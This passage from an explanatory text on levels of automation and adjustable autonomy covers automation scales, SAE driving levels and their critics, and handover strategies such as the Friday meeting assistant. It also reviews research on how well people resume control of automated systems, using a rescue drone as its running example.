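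The scale also applies to one decision at a time. During the same minute, the drone might be at Level 10 for correcting its balance in a gust, at Level 5 for investigating warm shapes and at Level 1 for choosing the search area. Goodrich and Schultz report an argument by Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman that such scales are most useful when applied to each subtask separately, and that a level for a whole machine is an average over its subtasks. The drone's average would be 5.3, which is not its level for any of the three subtasks. The levels are also only ranked, so an average of them has no precise meaning.

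Goodrich and Schultz prefer a scale that runs from direct control of the robot to collaboration between peers. They argue that collaboration may be harder to achieve than full autonomy, because the robot must act entirely alone at the right moments and work with a person the rest of the time. A drone that ignores its operator would be at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but on Goodrich and Schultz's it would rank below one that consults its operator when appropriate.

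### Four kinds of work, rated separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the ten-level approach in 2000 by separately rating four steps from low to high: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The original ten levels mostly concern the last two steps. A machine can do much of the first two and still leave the choice entirely to a person.

For acquiring information, a low rating might mean that the drone points its camera where the operator tells it to. At a higher level, it would highlight warm spots but still show her the whole image, and at an even higher level it would filter out everything else. This filtering saves her the most work, but she can't notice what it has removed. For analysis, the drone might project a walker's tracks a few hundred metres ahead or, at a higher level, combine tracks, weather and terrain into one estimate of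 where the walker is now.

Separate ratings make it easy to describe machines that are hard to rank by overall autonomy, such as a satellite navigation unit and a car's cruise control. The navigation unit rates high for analysis and fairly high for decision because it works out a route and recommends it, but it does not act on the recommendation. Cruise control adjusts the car's speed without help but plays no part in deciding where the car goes.

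Unlike the 1978 scale, the 2000 model was also meant to help designers. A designer picks a provisional level of automation for each kind of work and considers how it would affect the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills. She then revises the levels based on how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. Parasuraman and his co-authors were most cautious about automating decisions where a mistake could have serious consequences. The procedure depends on researchers being able to predict how a given level will affect people, and much of the later dispute is about whether they can.

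The profile still averages across different tasks. The drone's "analysis", for example, includes both estimating its remaining battery, which it may do perfectly, and telling a person from a deer, which it may do badly.

### The driving levels

The best-known levels today are those for cars in standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering body. They depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there.

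| Level | While the feature is engaged |
|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief interventions from the car |
| 1 | The feature either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest |
| 2 | The feature steers and controls speed, and the driver watches the road and responds |
| 3 | The feature does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must take over when it requests this |
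| 4 | The feature does all the driving under certain conditions and can bring the car to safety without a person |
| 5 | The feature does all the driving wherever a human driver could |

A level describes the feature that is engaged, so one car can change level several times during a trip. A "Level 3 car" is only a car that has a Level 3 feature. For example, a driver leaves home with no feature engaged, at Level 0. On the main road she engages adaptive cruise control (Level 1), which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. When she adds a feature that keeps the car in the centre of its lane, the two together make Level 2. In a motorway queue, a traffic-jam feature takes over the whole driving task at Level 3. She can then look away from the road, but has to take the wheel again when the car prompts her. After the queue, she drives home at Level 0.

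The driver's duties change with each of these steps. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, from MIT's AgeLab, reports that consumers are often confused about what the automation in their cars can do. It suggests telling people simply whether they are "driving" or "riding". This would help at Level 2, where a driver whose hands are idle is still driving. It fits Level 3 less well, because the person in the motorway queue is riding but, unlike a passenger, must stay awake.

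The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the feature is designed to do, so the level does not measure how well the feature does it. The level also gives little indication of the range of conditions in which the feature can operate. A shuttle that drives itself along one quiet campus road is at Level 4, two levels above a car that can steer and control its speed on every motorway in the country. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the feature works. J3016 requires manufacturers to state these conditions separately, as the feature's "operational design domain", and anyone comparing two vehicles needs to know both the conditions and the level.

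Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the J3016 scale excludes automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though these systems intervene in steering and speed. The standard covers only automation that takes over part of the driving for a sustained period, so a car that brakes by itself for a child in the road may be at Level 0 while it does so. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that this may be a useful simplification, but they doubt how well it can serve as a framework for design and regulation. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has nevertheless adopted the levels, and laws refer to them.

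### What is wrong with levels

The Defense Science Board wanted to drop levels of autonomy mostly because of how the armed services had used them. In the Board's account, Sheridan meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing the interaction between human and machine at any given time during a mission, but the services turned them into development roadmaps, with higher levels as later milestones. Using the levels this way assumes that a vehicle operates at one level, that each level is harder to build than the one below, and that the user needs a higher level.

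None of these assumptions is part of the 1978 scale. A drone that descends over every warm shape without asking is at Level 7 or above and is easy to build. A Level 5 drone that waits for approval but whose suggestions are nearly always right is much harder to build and probably more useful. An army that made Level 7 its target for the year would get the worse drone. The Board's objection to roadmaps therefore applies to a misuse of the levels, though it is an easy mistake to make, because people who see a scale from 1 to 10 tend to assume that 10 is the goal.

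The Board also objects that a system can be at several levels at once, because functions run concurrently and people delegate only some of them. This is a problem for any scale that gives a whole vehicle one number, but not for a scale that rates single functions. Miller and Parasuraman's advice, the four separate ratings and SAE's focus on features are all steps toward rating functions individually.

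The Board's weakest objection seems to be that levels are discrete while autonomy is a continuum. Wind speed is also continuous, and sailors sort it into the numbered forces of the Beaufort scale without trouble. The Board does not reject all ranking either, since its own chapter on spacecraft describes degrees of autonomy from limited to full.

The Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers examine a system from three points of view: who in the chain of command uses each capability, how the allocation changes over the mission, and which trade-offs the design makes. It listed five trade-offs. One is between optimality and resilience. A drone that computes the shortest search path from a map gives excellent results while the map is right, but may do badly after a storm brings down trees. Another is between efficiency and thoroughness in planning, where too much emphasis on efficiency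 can lock the system into a wrong plan. The proposal requires designers to write down choices they often make without noticing. But it produces no ranking, so buyers can't use it to determine which of two drones is more autonomous, which they will probably still want to know.

Bradshaw and colleagues agree with the Board and add seven objections, two of which concern the scales themselves. The first is that the levels are not consistently ordered. When a machine has much more self-directedness than self-sufficiency, it is unclear whether it belongs high or low on the scale. A drone that the team lets loose in a forest it can't handle is at Level 10 of the 1978 scale if nobody can intervene. That scale ranks what people permit the machine to do and does not measure its ability, however carefully the levels are applied.

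The other objection to the scales is that they describe how to divide duties, while many of the hard problems are about teamwork. Suppose the drone and its operator identify the shape together, with the drone circling for a better angle while the operator studies the image and moves the drone's search pattern in response to what she sees. None of the ten levels describes this, because at each one the computer either offers something to the person or acts in her place.

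Most of Bradshaw and colleagues' remaining objections concern habits of thought that levels encourage. People come to imagine that work proceeds in sequence when much of it happens at once, or that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. When the drone takes over steering, the operator has the new task of watching the steering. Someone can use a scale without making these mistakes. Bradshaw and colleagues also object that autonomy is relative to the context of the activity. This is a problem for a bare number, but less so for an SAE level stated with its operational design domain, or for ALFUS.

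Critics complain that levels of automation give designers too little guidance. Sheridan replies that the original paper was never meant to give any. That is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, but not of the 2000 model, which did offer guidance, or of the research that followed it.

### The 2018 exchange

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to this question in March 2018. David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on levels of automation since the 1990s, wrote the opening paper. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the special issue arose from concern that research methods were lagging behind the vehicles manufacturers were releasing.

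Kaber defended levels of automation. As Jamieson and Skraaning report his argument, he acknowledged that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, and that a description of levels has little value for design if it can't be connected to actual performance. He still thought levels were useful, and the best thing his field could offer designers until someone found a replacement. As a remedy, Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, calls for more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level. For the driving levels, his example, these would describe how each allocation of tasks affects the driver's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

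Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear plant simulators, replied that the data for this will never exist. They quote a 1985 warning that methods for allocating functions depended on large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to each new design, which nobody was likely to collect. The number of possible profiles supports their argument, since four kinds of work with only five levels each give 625, and a finer scale would give more.

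Jamieson and Skraaning also examined the evidence that levels of automation predict performance. The main source was a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and her colleagues. It covered 18 experiments and found that more automation went with better routine performance but more trouble when the automation failed. Only four of the experiments had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four and added one of their own, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. For each study they report a rank correlation, which is 1 if every rise in automation goes with a better result, −1 if every rise goes with a worse one, and 0 if there is no pattern.

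For routine performance of the main task, the correlation was 0 in three of the five studies. It was 1 in a study of airline pilots and −0.816 in a study of military personnel working outside their expertise. In the nuclear study, the operators' awareness of the situation rose with automation. But in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley expects that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information.

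This is a reason to distrust predictions for complex work, but it doesn't refute them. There are only five studies, and some of the zeros may hide real effects, because the method counts a difference between levels only if it is statistically significant and experiments with professionals tend to be small. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method, and they accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions for simple work environments. But they establish that designers of cockpits and control rooms can't rely on results from students who had a few hours' training.

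Their examples from industry support the same conclusion. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies for pilots and later dropped them. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently, and the resulting combinations don't form a single scale from less to more automation. The revised policies let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or six meetings on the levels. At a workshop in 2014, a software architect from the group asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. The drilling example is only an anecdote from one workshop. The airlines' experience is better evidence because they had tried the levels in daily operation, but it shows only that a single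 scale failed for a whole flight deck.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Christopher Wickens (2017), one of the creators of the 2000 model, defends it by arguing that both simplifying and elaborating it can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. His revised model combines the four kinds of work and their levels into one "degree of automation", which rises when the machine does more of any kind of work or takes on a later kind. Designers can then weigh gains in normal operation against losses when the automation fails. According to Kaber's summary, Wickens accepted that the model has to account for sudden jumps in how people respond as automation increases. The combined degree makes the theory easier to test, but it also brings back the single number that the separate ratings had replaced.

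Mica Endsley defends levels of autonomy for a narrower purpose. In her model of how people oversee autonomous systems, the level is one design choice among several. Designers choose a level for each function and decide when it applies. Oversight also depends on the interface and on the operator's attention and trust. Most of the Defense Science Board's objections don't apply to levels used this way, since nobody has to give the whole vehicle a single level or keep it fixed. Teamwork remains a problem, however. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether the crew should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented the rest, and whether one crew member or all of them should communicate with it. They report that research on levels gave them no useful guidance.

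The two sides are closer on practice than their language suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning think that levels may not last beyond the conceptual phase of a design. In his 2019 scheme, Kaber uses the original kind of level only in that phase, to list feasible allocations, and uses other methods for detailed design, testing and operation. They still disagree about detailed design. Kaber wants to use his more descriptive levels there, but Jamieson and Skraaning don't expect refining the same concept to improve predictions.

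Kaber's summary of the exchange also includes an objection from Neelam Naikar that would apply even to a perfect scale. She argued that designers need to know who *can* do each task, while levels record only who does it. If both the operator and the drone can steer, either can take over when the other is busy or fails. A record that the drone is steering at Level 7 doesn't show whether the operator could steer instead.

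## How the division of work changes during a mission

If the rescue drone and its operator can both steer, control can pass between them mid-flight. The drone steers well over open ground but badly among branches, so the best division of work may change during the search. A design has *adjustable autonomy* if the operator, the machine or both can change this division while the machine is working. A *handover* occurs when a function passes from one to the other during a mission.

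### The phases of a mission

The Defense Science Board advised designers to look at how the division of work changes over time, and offered a simple timeline of three phases: initiation, implementation and termination. During initiation, software can plan a route and prepare for possible problems, people can set which decisions they delegate and within what limits, and the vehicle can take off by itself. During implementation, an aircraft often follows waypoints unaided, and further software could watch for failures or for changes that make the plan obsolete. During termination, the vehicle can sort its data, fly home and land.

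The Board thought that most of the work on autonomy so far had gone into the routine middle of missions, such as following a planned route. Yet take-off and landing can matter more than their length suggests. The Board estimated that automating them could reduce 30 per cent of the operating costs of the Predator, a remotely piloted military aircraft. It counted automatic take-off and landing among the capabilities that were already proven but underused. A take-off lasts only minutes and would count for almost nothing in an average over the whole flight, but someone with the right training has to be available for every one.

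Several functions run at once within each phase, and the work of each function can be divided differently between human and machine. The table shows this for one flight of the rescue drone, with the implementation phase split in two.

| Function | Planning and take-off | Open ground | Forest edge | Return and landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | Shared | Machine | Human | Machine |
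| Steering | Machine | Machine | Human | Machine |
| Keeping balance in the wind | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identifying people | – | Human | Shared | – |
| Watching the battery | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Deciding whether to continue | Human | Shared | Shared | Human |

The drone works alone in 12 of the 22 filled cells. "Mostly autonomous" might therefore describe the mission as a whole, but it would not describe the forest edge, where the drone performs only two of the six functions alone (keeping its balance and watching its battery). A separate label for each phase would not work either, because no column has the same entry throughout.

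The drone can also become more autonomous in one function while becoming less autonomous in another. When it reaches the trees, the operator takes over route planning and steering. She is then too busy to study every image, so the drone starts to mark warm shapes that might be people for her to confirm.

The drone and the operator can share a task in different ways. Identifying a person requires both of them, because the drone has to mark a shape and the operator has to confirm it. Either one can end the search. The drone turns back when its battery runs low, and the operator can call it home for any reason. If she looks away for five minutes, nobody confirms a sighting, but the drone can still turn back.

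### What sets off a change

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), a paper on robots that take electric-car batteries apart, lists common triggers for shifting control, or what it calls variable autonomy: the context, the operator's workload, the phase of the mission and the condition of the robot.

A new phase is the easiest trigger to plan for, since the team can agree before launch that the operator will steer near the trees. A motor failure comes without warning, but a sensor can usually detect it. Workload is harder to detect because the operator may be struggling long before she asks for help, and if she answers slowly, the drone can't distinguish overload from thinking.

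Performance can serve as a trigger too. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), a navigation planner computes how well the robot and its operator should be doing if nothing were holding them back. A second program compares this with what they are achieving:

error = expected performance − actual performance

The program decides when to switch between joystick control and self-driving by using the error, which is the difference between the planner's estimate of progress and the actual progress. Suppose the estimate for a rescue drone is two hectares a minute and it is covering half a hectare. The error of 1.5 might mean that the operator is in difficulty, or that she is flying slowly because she has seen something under a tree. In the second case, the program would take over the steering just when she needed it. The designers tuned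 the program on earlier experiments, using the switches that human operators had made to improve performance. That should reduce such mistakes, provided the earlier experiments included similar situations.

When the radio link is lost, every function in the table passes to the drone without anyone choosing this, whether or not the drone can perform it. The operator can no longer object to what the drone does. She can only decide beforehand whether it should hover, climb to find a signal or return to base. The Defense Science Board considered automatic return to base after a loss of communications another proven and underused capability.

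### Who may change the allocation

The operator changes the division of work in an *adaptable* design, the machine changes it in an *adaptive* design, and either can change it in a *mixed-initiative* design. For example, the operator of an adaptable drone takes the controls when she sees trees ahead. An adaptive drone gives her the steering when its camera detects branches. With mixed initiative, whichever of them detects the trees first makes the change.

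*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) defines initiative as mixed only when "each member is authorized to intervene and seize control". A drone that advises its operator to take over would still be adaptable, because the operator still makes the decision. Initiative can concern anything from the robot's movements to the mission's goals, so a design might let the drone take over the steering but never the choice of search area.

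Adaptable designs use knowledge that only the operator has, but she also has to watch for the right moment to switch. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) compared the three arrangements and found that people did better on the main task when a program could also switch, or made all the switches, than when only they could switch. They also finished a secondary task faster in those two conditions, perhaps because they had less switching to think about.

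In the mixed condition, the program started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, so those switches are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The condition in which the program had sole charge is better evidence, because its timing there was at least as good as the operators'. But the robot had only two modes, while the rescue drone has six functions to allocate, and a good rule for when to hand over the steering would not cover the other five.

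### One operator in a quarry

Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, tested an adaptable design on physical robots outdoors. They used a quarry near Neuheim in Switzerland, in February snow and wet soil, to rehearse a search for minerals on the Moon. One operator, who could not see the site directly, supervised the robots as they looked for rocks and patches of coloured sand. The team had five robots, but water damage disabled one before the measured run.

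The operator could move any robot, or the whole team, between three levels at any time:

- At *mission level*, the robots claim objectives for themselves and exchange plans so that they don't pursue the same one.
- At *task level*, the operator changes what one robot is doing, for example by sending it to a particular position.
- At *driver level*, she controls its movements directly, though software may still stop it from walking into an obstacle.

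The robots differed greatly in how much manual control they needed. Dilly, a four-legged scout, needed it for 0.1 per cent of the mission, and Husky, a wheeled robot that took measurements, for 4.3 per cent. Donkey, a four-legged robot with scientific instruments, needed it for 12.4 per cent, mainly because the operator had to position the robot precisely before each automatic measurement. Spot, another scout, needed it for 17 per cent, because a software and network fault kept its autonomous program from running at first.

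The four shares average 8.45 per cent, but because one person did all the driving, her share was their sum, almost 34 per cent of the mission. Oberacker and colleagues report that the operator spent 31.4 per cent of the mission on remote control, 27.3 per cent on active monitoring and 19.5 per cent on troubleshooting, so she was busy for 78.2 per cent of it. Some of this work was marking rocks by hand, because the only robot that could detect them automatically was missing.

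The robots completed 14 of 17 measurements, and the operator kept the mission going by giving more attention to the robots in trouble and leaving the others alone. The test was a single 40-minute mission with no comparison run at fixed autonomy levels, so it can't show how much adjusting the levels helped. The operator also placed most of the objectives herself, so even at the highest level the robots were mostly choosing among her goals.

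### What passes across in a handover

A handover involves information as well as control. When the operator takes over steering at the forest edge, she also needs the drone's speed, its correction for the wind and a record of the ground it has covered. When she gives the steering back, the drone needs an instruction either to return to the point where she interrupted it or to continue from its new position.

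In the quarry, the robot and two people shared the work of taking a single measurement. The robot moved into place and sent an image of the target to a second workstation, where a researcher picked the exact spot to measure. The operator turned that spot into a position for the robot's arm, allowing for the limits of its joints, and the robot took the measurement. The researcher and the operator could leave the geology and the joints to each other, respectively, but each needed the previous person's choice in a usable form. People can also give the machine a goal. The operators of the battery-dismantling robots can change the objective in ordinary language while the robots are working, and a language model and a separate data filter check the result.

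Both sides also need to know that the handover has happened, or each may think the other is steering. When two pilots share a cockpit, one says "you have control" and the other replies "I have control". A robot can signal the handover through touch. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), the operator controls a pair of robot arms through two handles, which let her feel when an assistance program intervenes. Control returns to her when the assistance ends. The study divided 30 people into three groups of ten, each with a different kind of intervention. Each person tried only one kind, so that improvement through practice would not be mistaken for help from the robot.

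A missing confirmation can make a robot's records misleading. At the quarry, Husky was taking measurements, but its program did not register that it had started, probably because it never received confirmation of its claim to an objective. Its records therefore list 80.8 per cent of the mission as planning. An operator who trusted such a record might reassign a robot that was already working.

Some robots have no distinct moment of handover because they blend two sets of commands. A common form is

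motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a study in which people use a dial to set α, which ranges from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot has full control). Its questions include how far apart two settings must be before people notice a difference, and how often they turn the dial during a trial.

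Blending can hide a conflict. If α is 0.5 and the person and the robot give equally strong commands in opposite directions, the arm stands still. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses a measure of such conflicts in its tests on a robot arm:

disagreement = 1 − average of cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the person's command and the robot's. Disagreement is 0 if the commands always point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. In some trials, the participant had to switch goals partway through, and the robot's program then had to adjust to the new goal. To keep these trials comparable, the experimenters defined an invisible virtual line and used a sound to tell participants to switch when the arm reached it. The study compares unassisted control, plain blending, and blending in which the robot also communicates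 its guidance to the user. The comparison is useful because, with plain blending, the user must infer the robot's goal from the arm's movement.

### Asking, waiting and taking back control

A machine that hands a decision to a person also needs a plan for what to do if that person doesn't answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe learned this from office software at their own institute, part of the University of Southern California, and describe it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each user had an assistant program called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give presentations. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time.

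The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each decision, then asked its user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are chains of questions that lead to a choice. One tree picked the action and the other determined whether to ask first. But when Friday asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without hearing from the missing person. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone.

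The results were sometimes worse. Tambe's assistant cancelled his meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. One assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't include the nuisance to everyone else.

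Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with *transfer-of-control strategies*. Each strategy is a preplanned sequence of handovers and changes to arrangements with other people. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent (here, Friday) decide, and D for a change such as postponing the meeting. The five-minute rule is written H(5)A. In HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and finally decides for itself.

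The value of asking and then acting alone at time T is

V = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q(human) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] · [Q(agent) − W(T)]

P(t) describes when an answer is likely to come, Q is the quality of a decision, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t. The first part covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

A simplified case with the rescue drone shows how this works. The drone has found a warm shape. The operator's answer would be worth 10 and the drone's own guess 6, and waiting one minute costs 1. If p is the probability that she replies within that minute, asking yields

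p(10 − 1) + (1 − p)(6 − 1) = 5 + 4p

Acting at once yields 6, so asking is better only if p is greater than 0.25. The drone could also keep waiting until she replies. If the chance of a reply stays at p every minute, the average wait is 1/p minutes and the value is 10 − 1/p.

| Chance of a reply each minute | Act at once | Ask, then act after one minute | Ask and keep waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 5.4 | 0 |
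| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8.2 | 8.75 |

The one-minute limit is never the best choice. If asking was worthwhile at the start, waiting for a reply is just as worthwhile a minute later, because nothing has changed. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that has handed a decision to a person should leave it with them when the harm from waiting doesn't grow faster over time and the chance of a reply stays constant.

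Time limits become useful when waiting becomes more harmful. Suppose a ground team is walking towards the drone, and a second minute of delay would reduce the gain by 5 because the team would have to stop. If the first minute passes without a reply, the drone can act and gain 6, or wait and gain at most 10 − 5 = 5, so it should take the decision back, however likely a reply is.

Now suppose that the drone can ask the team to check a nearby hut first. This costs half a point and brings the price of the second minute back down to 1. The request matters only if the first minute passes without a reply, which has probability 1 − p, and it then improves on acting alone by 4p − 1.5. On average it adds

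(1 − p)(4p − 1.5)

This is 0.06 if p is 0.4, 0.39 if p is 0.7 and about 0.12 if p is 0.95. An operator who hardly ever replies won't use the extra time, and one who nearly always replies seldom needs it. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where changing the arrangements helped most when a reply was moderately likely.

At the institute, no single strategy did well in every situation. The chance of a reply depended on where people were. Users answered a message on their office computer in about five minutes on average, but took about an hour on a handheld device. For someone with an active part in a small meeting who was in her office, the model's value was 14.8 if Friday decided immediately, 41.9 if it asked first and then acted, and −277 if it waited indefinitely. For someone with a passive part in a large meeting who was away from the department, asking first and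 acting at once were both worth 14.6.

The new version of Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process. This model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what happens next, so that a program can calculate the best action for every situation. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and users could also forbid it to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

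Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of the postponements on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier serious mistakes recurred, and that in most of the remaining ones Friday asked a few minutes too early. The developers were judging their own system in their own research group, with no comparison group using the old version. Still, the old mistakes were so conspicuous that users would almost certainly have noticed a repeat.

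The users changed their habits too. Some started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting. The model assumes that a person answers with a certain probability after a certain delay. It does not account for people learning how the machine behaves and planning around it.

To see whether longer strategies are useful elsewhere, Scerri and colleagues generated random combinations of 3 to 25 decision-makers. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. The harm from waiting rose exponentially in all of them, which favours taking control back, so the share would probably be lower in work where delays do little harm. Even at the institute, choosing a presenter by auction didn't need the full model, because three lines of code that asked the team leader and then acted gave the same results.

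### Working together instead of taking turns

Transfer-of-control strategies assume that somebody holds each decision at any given time. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, argue that this assumption overlooks what makes joint work difficult. In years of work on adjustable autonomy, they found it hard to identify what to adjust and when, and even harder to predict how a change would affect the rest of the system. They also quote an older warning from organisation theory that, if people take the idea of assigning tasks literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated". The problems remain, but the list of assignments does not mention them.

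Johnson and colleagues start instead from *interdependence*, the relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is hard if one party can't do its part without the other, and soft if it is an opportunity to do better together. If the drone can't recognise a person wrapped in a foil blanket, it has a hard dependency on its operator. If she mentions that the lost walker has a dog, or the drone warns her that the wind is rising, they are using soft dependencies. These exchanges don't transfer any function between operator and drone, so they would not appear in the phase table.

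Help also creates new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer has to navigate alone, but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, once the drone starts marking warm shapes, the operator needs to know which kinds it tends to miss.

Johnson and colleagues give designers three requirements:

- *Observability* means that each party makes the relevant parts of its own state, and of what it knows about the task, visible to the other. The drone shows which ground it has searched and how sure it is about a shape.
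- *Predictability* means that each can rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions. The operator knows that the drone climbs before it turns for home, so she doesn't steer another drone above it.
- *Directability* means that each can influence the other. She can send the drone back to a gap in the trees, and it can direct her attention to one part of the image.

They don't advise designers to maximise any of these, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. To find out how much is enough, the designer breaks the task into parts and rates how well each party could do each part and how much it could support the other. At the forest edge, the drone might identify people fairly reliably, and the operator could make the result more reliable. This answers Naikar's complaint that levels of automation leave out who *can* do a task.

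The criticism is strong against the cells marked "shared", which tell a designer the least about what to build. It is weaker against transfer-of-control strategies, which do account for the harm of keeping other people waiting. Friday also had a form of directability, because its users could set limits. Johnson and colleagues base their own model on one by Terry Fong (2001), which they consider among the best accounts of people and machines working together. Fong's robot used a transfer of control with a time limit. It asked its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time.

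Johnson and colleagues accept that the alternatives in their analysis can be seen as the options in adjustable autonomy. Their method is best understood as a way of designing the support around an allocation, and it leaves some questions of allocation open. The drone has only one set of rotors, so if the operator steers left around a tree while the drone steers right, a rule still has to determine which command reaches the motors.

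## How well people take back control

Suppose the rescue drone's software gives the operator's commands priority, so that she has formal control: her stick movements reach the motors as soon as she takes over. To have actual control, she must also understand what the drone is doing and have time to act before it reaches a tree. A designer can guarantee formal control in the software, but actual control depends largely on what the operator was doing before she took over.

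### From watching to a late response

Researchers call this difficulty the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". The person is "out of the loop" only in the sense that she has lost track of what the machine is doing. She can still intervene.

The usual explanation is that an operator gradually loses *situation awareness* while the drone steers itself. Situation awareness is her grasp of what is around the drone, what it means for the mission and what is likely to happen next. When she steers, she sees at once how the drone responds to each correction, so she keeps learning about the wind and the motors. When she only watches, she gets less of this feedback, and if the drone flies well, her attention drifts to other work. When the drone gets into trouble, she may notice too late, or notice in time but make the wrong correction because her picture of the situation is out of date. Over a longer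 period she may also lose some of her skill at steering.

Endsley separates detecting a failure from understanding the system's state. An alarm helps with detection but may do little for understanding. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a normal approach speed would make the aircraft descend nearly four times too fast. If so, the automation correctly carried out the crew's instruction. The pilots could have corrected the descent at any time, but only if they realised it was wrong.

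In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task and the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. They varied how much control the students kept, and then the expert system failed. Students with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. For this experiment, the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and her colleagues gives a rank correlation of −0.837 between the degree of automation and both the students' awareness and their performance after the failure. The correlation with workload was 0, so overwork is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris suggest that the students shifted from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

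However, automation does not always reduce awareness. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, participants controlled a changing simulated process at various levels of automation. In the meta-analysis, automation in that experiment correlated +0.597 with awareness and +0.804 with workload. With more automation, these participants apparently had more to do and knew more about the situation.

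The evidence from driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but that the findings overall conflict. They describe a similar conflict over workload, which some studies found to be about the same as in manual driving. The chain is therefore best read as a possibility, and how often it happens depends on the task.

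### Missed failures

Researchers call it *complacency* when people watch a machine less carefully than its reliability warrants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced it in the laboratory within half an hour. Forty people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

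For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed the same, either high or low. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied. The constant group included people with an unreliable routine, which suggests that they relaxed because the routine was consistent and not only because it was reliable.

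When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. "Complacency" is therefore a slightly unfair word. Someone with three jobs has to neglect something, and it is reasonable to neglect the one a machine is already doing. An operator who only has to watch one drone may watch it well, at least for a while, but automation is usually meant to free her for other work.

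Three years later, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a remedy in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants again steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The engine task stayed automated for the control groups.

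All the groups missed most or many of the failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures than before once the automation was running again. About 40 minutes of the experiment remained, so the benefit was more than momentary, but the experiment can't show whether it would last a working day. The rescue team could do the same by having the operator steer for a few minutes over open ground, where mistakes do little harm, before the drone reaches the forest.

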